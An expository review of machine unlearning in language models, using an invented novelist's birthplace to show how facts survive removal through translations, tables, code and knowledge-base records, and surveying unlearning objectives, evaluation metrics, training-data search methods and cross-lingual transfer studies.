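# Facts That Survive Removal from a Language Model Through Other Languages, Code and Structured Data

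## What removing a fact means, and how a fact can survive it

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and nearly everything it can state about the world comes from its training data. Some of that data contains private details, copyrighted passages or instructions for dangerous work. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have personal information deleted. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so researchers look for ways to remove chosen knowledge from an existing model, a field called machine unlearning. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* that most current methods work in a single language, usually English.

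A person's birthplace is easy to delete from a database because it sits in one row, but a language model has no such row. Training on a document changes a very large number of numerical weights by small amounts, and the birthplace then appears only as a high probability for certain words after certain questions. Anyone who has to remove the birthplace must first decide exactly what to remove.

A fact here means a subject, a relation and an object, whatever the wording. A statement of the fact is one piece of training text that expresses it. Take an invented novelist, Nora Velling, born in the Polish port of Gdynia, and suppose that her birthplace stands in five places in a model's training data:

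| Where it stands | What the text looks like |
|---|---|
| English article | Nora Velling was born in Gdynia in 1961. |
| Russian article | Нора Веллинг родилась в Гдыне в 1961 году. |
| Knowledge-base triple | (Nora Velling, place of birth, Gdynia) |
| Row of a table | Velling, Nora; 1961; Gdynia; novelist |
| Python dictionary | `{"name": "Nora Velling", "birthplace": "Gdynia"}` |

The five statements express the same fact in very different forms. The Russian sentence shares no word with the English one, and Russian grammar changes the ending of the town's name (Гдыня becomes Гдыне). The triple comes from a knowledge base, a database such as Wikidata that stores facts as subject, relation and object. In the table, only the column heading, which may be two hundred lines above the row, identifies Gdynia as a birthplace.

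### Filtering and unlearning

Filtering removes statements of the fact from the data before training, so the model is never trained on them. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen the chosen data. Filtering gives the stronger guarantee, provided the search for those statements was complete, but each new removal request requires a full training run, and only the holder of the training data can do it. Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, a plan for research on unlearning across languages, point out that the developers of many downloadable models never released that data. They expect that provable removal will probably always require retraining on cleaned data, with unlearning as a stopgap that makes retraining less frequent. If they are right, a developer who regularly receives removal requests will end up using both methods.

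Success is usually defined by comparison with a retrained model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, divide the training data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which is everything else. The unlearned model should behave like a model trained only on the retain set. This is the reference model, also called the retrained model, the retain model or the retain-only oracle.

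This definition is about removing data, but Nora Velling asked for a fact to be removed. Suppose the forget set holds only the English article. The reference model has still been trained on the Russian article, the triple, the table row and the dictionary, so it may well answer "Gdynia". An unlearning method that matched this model perfectly would satisfy the definition, yet the resulting model could still give her birthplace. Meeting the definition fulfils her request only if the forget set covers every statement of the fact. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, name two major challenges in real unlearning, finding the forget set and the unlearning itself, and their benchmark addresses only the second.

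### How the birthplace survives

The simplest way for a fact to survive is for a statement of it to remain in the training data. If a filter deletes the English article, the model still trains on the other four statements, and any of them may be enough for it to learn where Velling was born.

Unlearning, which further trains a model to lose a fact it has already learned, can fail differently. A route is a pairing of query language and answer language, such as a Russian question with an English answer. Unlearning on English questions lowers the probability of "Gdynia" on the English route, but not necessarily by as much on other routes. When Xiang and colleagues taught a model invented facts in German and unlearned them in English, its score on German questions fell only from 90 to 49. The drop can also differ within one language, for example between a question and a line that ends in "Birthplace:".

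The birthplace can also survive because the test asked about it in too few ways. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which simple rewording of the questions raised the scores of "unlearned" models tenfold, with no change to the models themselves.

If a model still answers "Gdynia" to a Russian question after a removal, the reply alone doesn't show whether a statement of the fact stayed in the data or the unlearning missed a route. If the reference model gives the same answer, it was probably trained on a statement that should have been in the forget set, and the remedy is to search the data further. If the reference model can't answer, the unlearning fell short. This comparison isn't proof, because a model can sometimes infer or guess a birthplace from information about a person's parents and books.

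### TOFU, and the use of invented authors

Nobody can list every statement about a real person in a web-scale corpus, and hardly anyone can afford to train the reference model. Maini and colleagues avoided both problems by using fictitious people. Their benchmark, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU), contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the pairs from attributes fixed in advance, including birthplace, birth year, genre and the parents' professions. The researchers fine-tune an existing model, continuing its training on all 4,000 pairs, and then try to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For the reference model, they fine-tune the same base model on the remaining authors only. This takes about as much computation as the first fine-tuning, whereas a reference model for a real person would need a new training run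 from scratch.

The test is clean because the experimenters know every source of the knowledge to be removed. Llama-2-7B's answers scored 0.36 before fine-tuning and 0.98 afterwards on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the right answers. Inventing the authors was not enough to make their details hard to guess. In a trial with 50 authors and no fixed attributes, GPT-4 placed most births between 1970 and 1980, with a heavy concentration in 1975, and repeatedly used "echoes", "shadows" and "tides" in the book titles. A model could have guessed such details without reading the biographies, so the final version fixes the attributes first.

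*ICCU* (2026) still uses TOFU's 4,000 question-and-answer pairs and its forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%. But the original benchmark states its facts in English and supplies the complete forget set, so it cannot test what happens when a Russian article containing the fact is left behind. Xiang and colleagues therefore translated the pairs into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, built a test on TOFU and a second benchmark that covers 174 combinations of language and script. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's whole design may not reflect how models really learn and unlearn. A fact learned in a few passes of fine-tuning could well be easier to remove than one repeated hundreds of times during a model's main training.

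Even here, a fact and a question-answer pair are different things. Skow and colleagues show a question that asks for the full name of the author born in Baku on 12 October 1987. The birthplace is in the question, and Maini and colleagues compute their losses only on the words of the answer, so unlearning this pair makes the name less likely given the birthplace. The loss does not determine whether the birthplace also becomes less likely given the name.

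### The common unlearning objectives

Unlearning by fine-tuning means more training with a different objective. Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the changing model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$, and $\pi_0(y|x)$ for the same probability in the trained model before unlearning began. $F$ is the forget set, $R$ the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the examples in a set. (The papers on NPO and SimNPO call the starting model the "reference model". Maini and colleagues use those words for the model trained on the retain set alone, which is the meaning they have here.)

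Gradient ascent, which *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) counts among the most widely adopted methods, runs ordinary training backwards. Training normally makes the right answer more probable; gradient ascent makes it less so, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_F[\log \pi(y|x)]$$

This quantity has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues found that the pressure to lower an answer's probability does not weaken once the answer has become improbable, so the model keeps drifting until it produces gibberish. They named this failure catastrophic collapse.

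Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, to hold the rest of the model's knowledge in place:

$$\mathbb{E}_F[\log \pi(y|x)] - \mathbb{E}_R[\log \pi(y|x)]$$

Maini and colleagues draw one retain example for each forget example, which keeps the computation proportional to the size of the forget set, but the forget term is still unbounded.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is the repair that Zhang and colleagues proposed. It measures each answer against the starting model and has a floor at zero:

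$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, with $\beta$ setting how soon it shrinks. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.77 for an answer that has become a hundred times less likely, and 0.02 for one that has become $10^{20}$ times less likely. A drop that large is plausible for a long answer, because its probability is a product over all its words.

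SimNPO drops the comparison with the starting model and divides by the length of the answer, $|y|$, instead. With $\sigma$ for the function $1/(1+e^{-t})$, and with an optional margin left at its usual value of zero, the loss is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y|x)\right)\right]$$

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argue that NPO puts effort into answers the model had barely memorised and too little into those it had memorised well. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) objects that SimNPO no longer has a term that keeps the model near its starting point, and reports a marked loss of general ability even with a retain term added.

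Preference training towards "I don't know" borrows a method, direct preference optimization, that developers use to make models favour one reply over another. The refusal $y_{\text{idk}}$ is the preferred reply and the true answer $y$ the rejected one:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{idk}}|x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{idk}}|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

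Xiang and colleagues use this as their main objective. Maini and colleagues found it unstable and instead trained the model on a hundred variants of "I don't know". Bronec and Helcl doubt that refusal amounts to removal, because a model must retain some information about a person to decline questions about her specifically. They argue this without an experiment, but a comparison with the reference model supports them, because a model never trained on text about Nora Velling should treat questions about her like questions about any other unfamiliar person.

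Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, leaves the answer probabilities alone and works on the model's internal activity, the vector of numbers that a chosen layer computes at each word. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it, training pushes that vector towards a random one on forget text and keeps it close to the original on retain text. With $h$ for the vector in the changing model, $h_0$ for the original, $u$ for the random direction and $c$ for a scaling factor, the loss is

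$$\mathbb{E}_F\,\lVert h - c\,u\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_R\,\lVert h - h_0\rVert^2$$

Fan and colleagues compared most of these methods on TOFU, using the task in which a model must forget 5% of the authors. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned model and the reference model; a value near 1 means the test detects no difference. Model utility combines scores on the retained authors, real authors and world facts.

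| Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | below 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Training on "I don't know" | below 0.01 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The SimNPO row comes from the people who invented the method. Its utility figure understates the damage, since word overlap with the right answers fell from 0.98 to 0.54 on questions about the retained authors. All of the forget questions were in English.

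### Residual access

To compare a Russian question with an English one, or one model with another, an auditor needs a scale with fixed ends. Skow and colleagues define residual access as

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

where $p$ is the likelihood of the right answer in the unlearned model ($U$), the reference model ($O$, for oracle) and the trained model before unlearning ($FT$, for fine-tuned). To get $p$ they feed the model the question and then the right answer word by word, record the probability it gives to each next piece of the answer, and correct for length. For a whole route they average $p$ over all the questions before computing $R$. A result of 0 means that the unlearned model matches the reference; 1 means that unlearning removed nothing.

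Suppose someone unlearns Velling's birthplace with English questions and gets these invented values:

| Route | $p_{FT}$ | $p_O$ | $p_U$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English question, English answer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05 |
| Russian question, Russian answer | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 |

The English route retains 5% of the original gap, and the Russian route retains 70%. Skow and colleagues stop unlearning when an average of 5% remains in the languages they train on.

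The score depends heavily on the reference model. If that model's training data mistakenly included the Russian article, its likelihood for the right answer on the Russian route might be 0.50. The same unlearned model would then score (0.45 − 0.50) / (0.60 − 0.50) = −0.5, which looks like more than complete removal, even though the unlearned model still gives the right answer a likelihood of 0.45.

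$R$ can also be negative when the reference model is sound. Skow and colleagues measured an average removal of 110.5% for gradient difference on routes where the question and answer shared a language other than the one used for unlearning, so $R$ was about −0.1. Such a model assigns the true answer a lower probability than a model that never saw it, which is itself a sign that someone tried to remove something.

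The ratio is unreliable for a route if the trained model could barely recall the fact through that route before removal. If $p_{FT}$ is 0.12 and $p_O$ is 0.10, a change of 0.01 in $p_U$ changes $R$ by 0.5. An average over many facts can also hide some that remain intact. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions. If the gap between $p_{FT}$ and $p_O$ is the same for each, an $R$ of 0.05 is consistent with a model that lost 380 of the answers and kept 20 completely.

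## Finding the other statements of a fact in the training data

The auditor has to find the Russian article about Nora Velling before adding it to the forget set, and finding it requires access to the training data. Much of the research therefore uses Dolma, the published and mostly English corpus on which the Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo-7B model.

### Why to count the statements

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) found in two experiments, reported in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, that facts are harder to unlearn when they appear more often in the training data. They first wrote 10,000 biographies of invented people and trained small models on them from scratch. For one group of people, the models saw ten times as many biographies, with the same facts in different words. The researchers then unlearned question-answer pairs about either this group or an equally large group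 with the normal number of biographies. When they used gradient ascent to remove people's employers from the smallest model, scores on the questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete a biography, it still scored about 20 points higher on the frequent group. This gap did not appear when they unlearned by training on "I don't know" instead, because biography completion stayed above 98% for both groups.

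The second experiment tested OLMo-7B on real facts about countries' capitals. The median country in the frequent group appeared near its capital 1.7 million times in Dolma, compared with 4,897 times in the rare group. At a similar loss of general ability, unlearning reduced correct answers to reworded questions less for the frequent group than for the rare group. Even where the frequent group's correct answers did fall, the model still scored at least 99% on recognising the right answer as true.

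In the biographies, the frequent group also had more wordings, so the effects of repetition and variety can't be separated. All the counted statements were in English, so this work doesn't show whether a Russian sentence or a table row makes a fact as much harder to remove as an English sentence does. Still, a birthplace stated five times needs a different plan from one stated fifty thousand times, so the auditor should know which case applies before choosing a method.

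### Listing the names

The search starts with every name for the subject and the object. Knowledge bases help here. T-REx, a dataset that pairs Wikidata triples with Wikipedia sentences, gives each person or place a code and a list of alternative names. For Velling, who is invented, the auditor would have to write the list by hand:

| What to find | Forms to search for |
|---|---|
| Velling, Latin script | Nora Velling; Velling, Nora; N. Velling; any pen name or earlier surname |
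| Velling, Cyrillic | Веллинг (a woman's surname of this type keeps one form in Russian) |
| Gdynia, Latin script | Gdynia; the Polish forms Gdyni, Gdynię and Gdynią; the German names Gdingen and Gotenhafen |
| Gdynia, Cyrillic | Гдын followed by any ending |
| Gdynia, Cyrillic inside a data file | `\u0413\u0434\u044b\u043d` |

The last line is easy to forget, but many programs write non-Latin letters in data files as numeric codes, which a search for Гдыня will miss. Accented letters can also disappear. A web passage printed in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) has "Franais" instead of "Français". The letter may have been lost in the corpus or only in the printing, but searching for the damaged spelling takes almost no effort.

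### Matching names in whole documents

With the list ready, the auditor looks for documents that contain some form of both names. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, using a search index of the whole Dolma corpus to count such documents for 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Across all the languages together, the logarithm of the count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that OLMo-7B recalled the fact.

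The Chinese pair 法国 and 巴黎 almost certainly comes from Chinese text, but "France" and "Paris" could be English or French, so the count mixes the two languages. When Liu, Wang and colleagues dropped every fact whose names matched those in another language, 914 of the 1,197 English facts remained and the relation between frequency and recall still held. The mixing isn't a problem for someone compiling a forget set, who wants both the French and the English documents, but it matters later, when the auditor has to decide which languages to unlearn in.

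Searching sentence by sentence would miss many statements of a fact. One of the biographies that Krishnan and colleagues generated names Sandra Denise Wise in its first sentence and continues, "Her life was first influenced by Mount Croghan, SC." The second sentence states her birthplace without using her name or the word "born". An experiment with Persian likewise shows that deleting only the sentences that name both subject and object is not enough.

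Whole-document matching brings in many false hits, such as a review of a Velling novel set in Gdynia. Chang and colleagues sorted such candidates with a language model trained to classify whether one text implies another, checking three sentences at a time against the fact. In a hand check, the model had a false-positive rate of 13% and a false-negative rate of 11%, so an auditor can use such a model to decide what to read first, but shouldn't discard everything it rejects.

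### Other languages in an English corpus

The Cyrillic names are worth searching for even in a corpus labeled "English". Language filters usually classify whole pages, so an English article that quotes two Russian sentences stays in. Filters also make mistakes, and even a small error rate leaves a lot of foreign text in a large corpus. The training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a later model in the same family, contains 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If one token in a thousand were foreign, it would contain 4.6 billion foreign tokens. Blevins and Zettlemoyer reported in 2022 that common English corpora held hundreds of millions of foreign tokens even where the foreign share was below 1%.

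Liu, Wang and colleagues compared languages in Dolma by picking four very common tokens typical of each and counting how often pairs of them occurred. French ranked high and Ukrainian low. The method ranks languages without giving percentages, so it can't be used to determine how much Russian text Dolma contains.

### Tables, code and knowledge-base dumps

Filters designed for prose have unpredictable effects on the other formats. A language identifier relies on typical letter sequences and small words such as "the" or "und". The row "Velling, Nora; 1961; Gdynia; novelist" has hardly any of these, so its language label may depend mostly on the names. Quality filters tend to favour full sentences. The filters for C4, a cleaned web crawl, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and dropped every page that contained a curly bracket, to exclude code. These rules would have removed both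 Velling's table row and her Python dictionary. But many developers add code from software repositories under separate rules, and the dictionary could return that way. The auditor has to search each part of the corpus, because results from one part may not hold for another.

A knowledge-base dump needs its own search because it may not contain the names. Raw Wikidata records use a code for each place and write "place of birth" as P19, so the auditor must first look up the codes for Velling and Gdynia. Large tables have a similar problem if one file lists authors with a city number and another lists the cities, because the count of documents containing both names is then zero.

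### Tracing a model's answer word for word

The auditor can start from what the model writes instead of from a list of names. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds the parts of a model's answer that occur verbatim in the training data. The tool uses a sorted index of every position in the corpus, so it can search 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

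Suppose the model answers "Nora Velling was born in Gdynia." OLMoTrace finds the English article, which contains the whole clause. It misses the Russian one, which has no words in common with the answer. It would probably miss the triple as well, because it keeps only the longest matches. "Nora Velling" lies inside the longer match from the article, so the tool never looks up the other documents that contain just her name. It also shows at most ten documents for each match, chosen at random if there are more. That is enough for a reader curious about an answer, but an auditor who needs a full count should query the underlying index, infini-gram, directly, as Krishnan and colleagues did.

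OLMoTrace is weaker on code because each renamed variable or function interrupts the verbatim match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on programs with renamed variables and functions. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. Renaming may do less damage when a fact is stored as data. If someone renames `birthplace` to `b_place`, the string "Gdynia" doesn't change, so a search for "Gdynia" still finds it.

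### Ranking passages by words or by meaning

BM25, a standard formula in search engines, ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. It ignores word order, so "Nora Velling" also matches "Velling, Nora", and an English query can find the triple, the row and the dictionary. It scores long documents lower, so a table with thousands of rows should be indexed row by row. It treats Gdynia and Гдыня as unrelated words, so a query must include both to match both.

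Embedding search can find passages that share no words with the query. A separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A multilingual embedding model, trained to place translations close together, could retrieve the Russian article from an English query. Chang and colleagues tested an embedding model called Gecko on English text, where it did about as well as BM25. This result doesn't show how well it would work on Russian text or on table rows, which contain little for such a model to interpret. Embedding search may also handle rare names poorly. An article about a different novelist from the Polish coast could well score higher than a dictionary entry for the right one.

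### Influence, and how it differs from stating the fact

All these searches find texts that resemble the fact. Influence methods estimate which texts changed the model's answer. They use gradients: the gradient of a text, $\nabla \log \pi$, is the direction in which to move the model's weights to raise that text's probability fastest. The influence of a training text $z$ on answer $y$ to question $x$ is

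$$I(z) = \nabla \log \pi(y|x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \log \pi(z)$$

Here $H$ describes how steeply the training loss rises when the weights move, so it corrects for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each weight. If the two gradients point the same way after this correction, more training on $z$ should make the answer more likely, even if the texts have no words in common.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues measured influence across languages. They took two English queries, one about a chatbot facing shutdown and one a simple factual completion about water, and found the ten most influential English training texts for each. Then they translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same English texts again. Their influence on the translated queries was close to zero in a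 model with 810 million weights and grew with model size up to the largest model, which had 52 billion. For Velling, this suggests that influence could link a Russian article to an English question in a large model but would probably fail to in a small one. But the evidence comes from two queries, and the experiment measured how English texts influence queries in other languages. An auditor with an English forget set needs to measure how texts in other languages influence English queries.

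*How do languages influence each other?* (2023) made a fairer comparison by using training data with the same content in every language, so each language had an equal chance of supplying the most influential examples. *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (2023) describes the resulting measure as each language's share of those examples. The tasks were recognising paraphrases and judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the results don't show how a model learns a fact such as a birthplace.

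Grosse and colleagues found that a text had significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. "Gdynia is the birthplace of Nora Velling" puts the answer first, so it might rank very low for the question of where she was born. It still belongs in the forget set because it states the fact.

Chang and colleagues measured how far the passages that influence a model's answer differ from the passages that state the fact. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on the English part of C4 and searched all 365 million passages for 5,415 facts, using BM25, Gecko and their own gradient method, TrackStar. To measure a retrieved passage's actual effect, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded the change in the right answer's probability. They averaged this change over the top ten passages.

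| Method | Facts with a true statement in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The passages with the most influence on the model's answer often didn't state that answer. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top result said that he was born in Amsterdam. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, it was about another man called Alemayehu. This may be partly because influence was measured at the end of training, when a statement the model has learned well has little further effect on it. Even so, an auditor who deleted only TrackStar's top results would leave many statements of the fact in place and remove texts that never mention it. Word search is the better way to build a forget set. Measuring influence is more useful afterwards, if the reference model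 still answers "Gdynia" and nobody can find out why.

### The five statements

Velling's five statements show where the tools overlap. The table follows from how each tool works and not from an experiment.

| Search | English article | Russian article | Triple | Table row | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace on an English answer | yes | no | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely |
| BM25, English names | yes | no | yes | yes, if indexed by row | yes |
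| All names, whole documents | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Multilingual embeddings | yes | likely | likely | doubtful | doubtful |
| Influence on an English answer | likely | perhaps, in a large model | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The plain name search finds all five because each contains both names. It would miss a Russian interview in which Velling, introduced only as the author of her best-known novel, says that she grew up in the town where she was born and describes its harbour. Searching by embeddings or influence might find the interview, and a person would then have to decide whether it states the fact.

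## Recall in one language of facts learned in another

Suppose the auditor deletes the English article about Nora Velling before training but leaves the Russian one in. Someone then asks the new model, in English, where she was born. To answer correctly, the model has to recall in English a fact it learned from Russian text, which is a case of transfer. If transfer is weak, the auditor might be tempted to filter only the English text, because searching many more languages is a lot of work.

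Measuring transfer properly requires controlling what the model trains on in each language. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* by filtering facts out of Persian text, leaving the English text unchanged and asking questions in Persian. They therefore measured transfer from English into Persian. The removal problem usually involves transfer from a foreign language into English, so their numbers should be applied to it with caution.

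### Filtering 500 facts out of Persian text

The researchers started with an English model of 572 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. It had been trained on 187 billion tokens of English web text and code, and no Persian. They continued its training on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixing in 8.3 billion tokens of the original English and code so that the model would keep its English facts. It mostly kept them, scoring 55.2% on English questions with hard distractors before the Persian training and between 51.6% and 54.2% after it.

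Their dataset, SIFT, has 500 triples in 20 relations, such as (Albert Einstein, place of death, Princeton). A language model drafted the candidates and a native Persian speaker checked them. The team left out very common subjects because deleting every sentence that names Iran, China, Russia, Samsung or Microsoft would have removed about 6% of the Persian corpus.

They then trained on several versions of the Persian text. Co-occurrence removal deletes each sentence that names both the subject and the object. This takes care, because two Persian forms of "Einstein" and five of "physics" make ten pairs to search for. Subject removal deletes every sentence that names the subject. Another version replaces the deleted sentences with neutral ones that contain the name but none of the facts. As a control, the researchers deleted a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence that named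 any subject or object in SIFT.

For each fact, the model chose among five answers. The researchers put each answer into five Persian sentences and counted the answer with the highest average probability, corrected for length, as the model's choice. Random distractors are wrong answers drawn from other objects of the same relation. They make the test easy because the model can guess a birthplace from a Persian name when the choices are four European cities and one Iranian city. Hard distractors remove that clue because they are other major Iranian cities.

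| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy, hard distractors | Accuracy, random distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model only) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Sentences with subject and object removed | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
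| Subject sentences replaced by neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% | 35.2% |

Guessing would give 20%, but the English-only model already reaches 26.0%, so 26.0% serves as the floor. The full Persian corpus adds 20.6 points to it. The share of this gain that survives each removal is

$$\frac{40.0-26.0}{46.6-26.0}=\frac{14.0}{20.6}\approx 68\%$$

after co-occurrence removal, and

$$\frac{32.4-26.0}{46.6-26.0}=\frac{6.4}{20.6}\approx 31\%$$

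after subject removal. The calculation has the same form as residual access, with accuracy in place of likelihood and the English-only model in place of the reference model.

The filter's failure explains most of the 68%. Oji and colleagues looked at the facts that the model got wrong in English and so is unlikely to have carried over from English. The model still got 30.1% of these right in Persian after co-occurrence removal, but only 24.4% after subject removal, about the same as the English-only model's 24.1%. The researchers suspect that the model picked up facts from documents that name the subject in one sentence and the object in another, as the generated biography of Sandra Wise did. In the random-removal control, removing 7.79% of the corpus did not make the model worse, which rules out the smaller amount of text as the cause of the drop.

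The 31% is closer to a measure of transfer, but still an imperfect one. The floor comes from a model never trained on Persian, so some of the 6.4 points may reflect knowledge of the language, such as which religions or continents usually appear in Persian sentences. A true reference model would have been trained on Persian and English with the same facts missing from both. No such model exists here, because every version started from the same English one. Still, after subject removal, the model got 39.9% right in Persian on facts it knew in English and 24.4% on facts it didn't. For the English-only model, the figures were 27.5% and 24.1%. The much larger gap after Persian training is hard to explain without some transfer.

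With 500 facts, each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the scores are treated as independent, the surviving share ranges from 17% to 45% within one standard error. The share was similar, at 32%, when the researchers asked questions instead of giving the models statements to complete. Accuracy on the questions was 36.4% with the full corpus, 28.2% after subject removal and 24.3% for the English-only model.

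The neutral sentences gave a less stable result. They matter to the auditor's choice because a filter aimed at Velling's birthplace would leave her name in the training data, in reviews of her novels. Keeping the name in neutral sentences lowered accuracy from 32.4% to 28.0% with statements but raised it from 28.2% to 31.1% with questions. It remains unclear whether such mentions help a fact transfer between languages.

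### Frequent subjects transfer better

Recall in Persian depended heavily on how often English text named the subject. Among facts that the model knew in English, accuracy in Persian stayed near the floor after the Persian sentences were removed if the subject was named fewer than 1,000 times in the English corpus. For subjects named between 100,000 and 10 million times, the model got 46–51% right. For subjects named 1 to 10 million times, the model trained on the full Persian corpus got 82% right, so English text was a poor replacement for Persian text even for very famous subjects.

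The researchers also separated 386 general facts from 114 facts about people and things from the Persian-speaking world. Of the facts the model knew in English, it answered 41.5% of the general ones correctly in Persian after subject removal, but only 25.0% of the Persian-related ones. They attribute the difference to how often the subjects appear in the English corpus, where the median is 284 times for Persian-related subjects and 196,000 times for general ones.

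That explanation is plausible, but the 25.0% rests on very few facts. The model got 21.1% of the Persian-related facts right in English, barely above chance. That is 24 facts, most of them probably lucky guesses, and 25.0% of 24 is six. A model can't transfer a fact to Persian if it never learned it in English, so the result is weak evidence of how well culturally specific facts transfer once a model knows them. With random distractors the order reversed, to 55.2% for Persian-related facts and 48.7% for general ones, because a Persian name was often enough to identify the answer.

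The result also depends on the relation. Under subject removal, success at naming the country a capital city belongs to fell from 96% to 48%, and success at naming a country's continent fell from 92% to 52%. Place of death, which is similar to the birthplace relation in the Velling example, stayed near or below the floor even with the full Persian corpus. The model never learned those facts, so this experiment can't show whether they transfer.

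Liu, Wang and colleagues looked for transfer in a larger model without changing its data. They tested saved copies of OLMo-7B from throughout its training on the same multilingual facts that they had counted in Dolma. For each language, they found the number of documents that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't, then counted the recalled facts that fell below this cutoff. In Russian, the cutoff was 370 documents, and the model recalled 330 facts that fell below it, more than a quarter of all the facts. They attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are common.

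This may overstate transfer. The exceptions cluster in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, where a model can often guess. The cutoff was also high, at 3,068 documents for Turkish and 3,485 for Arabic, so even a fact that appeared in 2,000 Turkish documents counted as an exception, though the model may have learned it from those documents. SIFT's subject removal avoids this problem because it leaves no Persian sentence that names the subject.

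In the OLMo-7B study, the model reached about 80% accuracy in English after 50,000 training steps and gained little over the next 350,000. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, it could recall more than 60% of the exceptions within the first 20,000 steps. If a deletion request arrives halfway through training, cleaning the remaining data is probably too late for any fact that was common in the first half.

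### Facts that only one Wikipedia covers

Researchers studying transfer in large commercial models can't filter the training data, so *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikipedia as a substitute. Its questions come from articles that existed in only one of 12 languages in July 2023. A language model helped write the questions, and people checked them and their translations into the other 11 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who has an article only in the German Wikipedia. The benchmark has 384 questions, each in 12 languages, and the model must answer from memory.

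Overall success is the share of cases in which the model answers correctly both in the language of the article and in the other language. The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the other language, counting only those the model got right in the article's language. Dividing overall success by the transfer score gives the share it got right in the article's language, shown in the last column. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Goldman and Shaham (2025), who announced the benchmark on Google's research blog.

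| Model | Overall success | Transfer score | Right in the article's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 77.0% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1% | 38.9% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% | 12% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9% |

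Goldman and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models struggle to share knowledge between languages. That is a fair reading for someone who wants a model to serve every language equally, but an auditor checking whether facts have been removed worries that models share too much. A transfer score of 77% means that the model could recall in a second language about three in four of the facts it knew in the first, even though the second language had no Wikipedia article about them.

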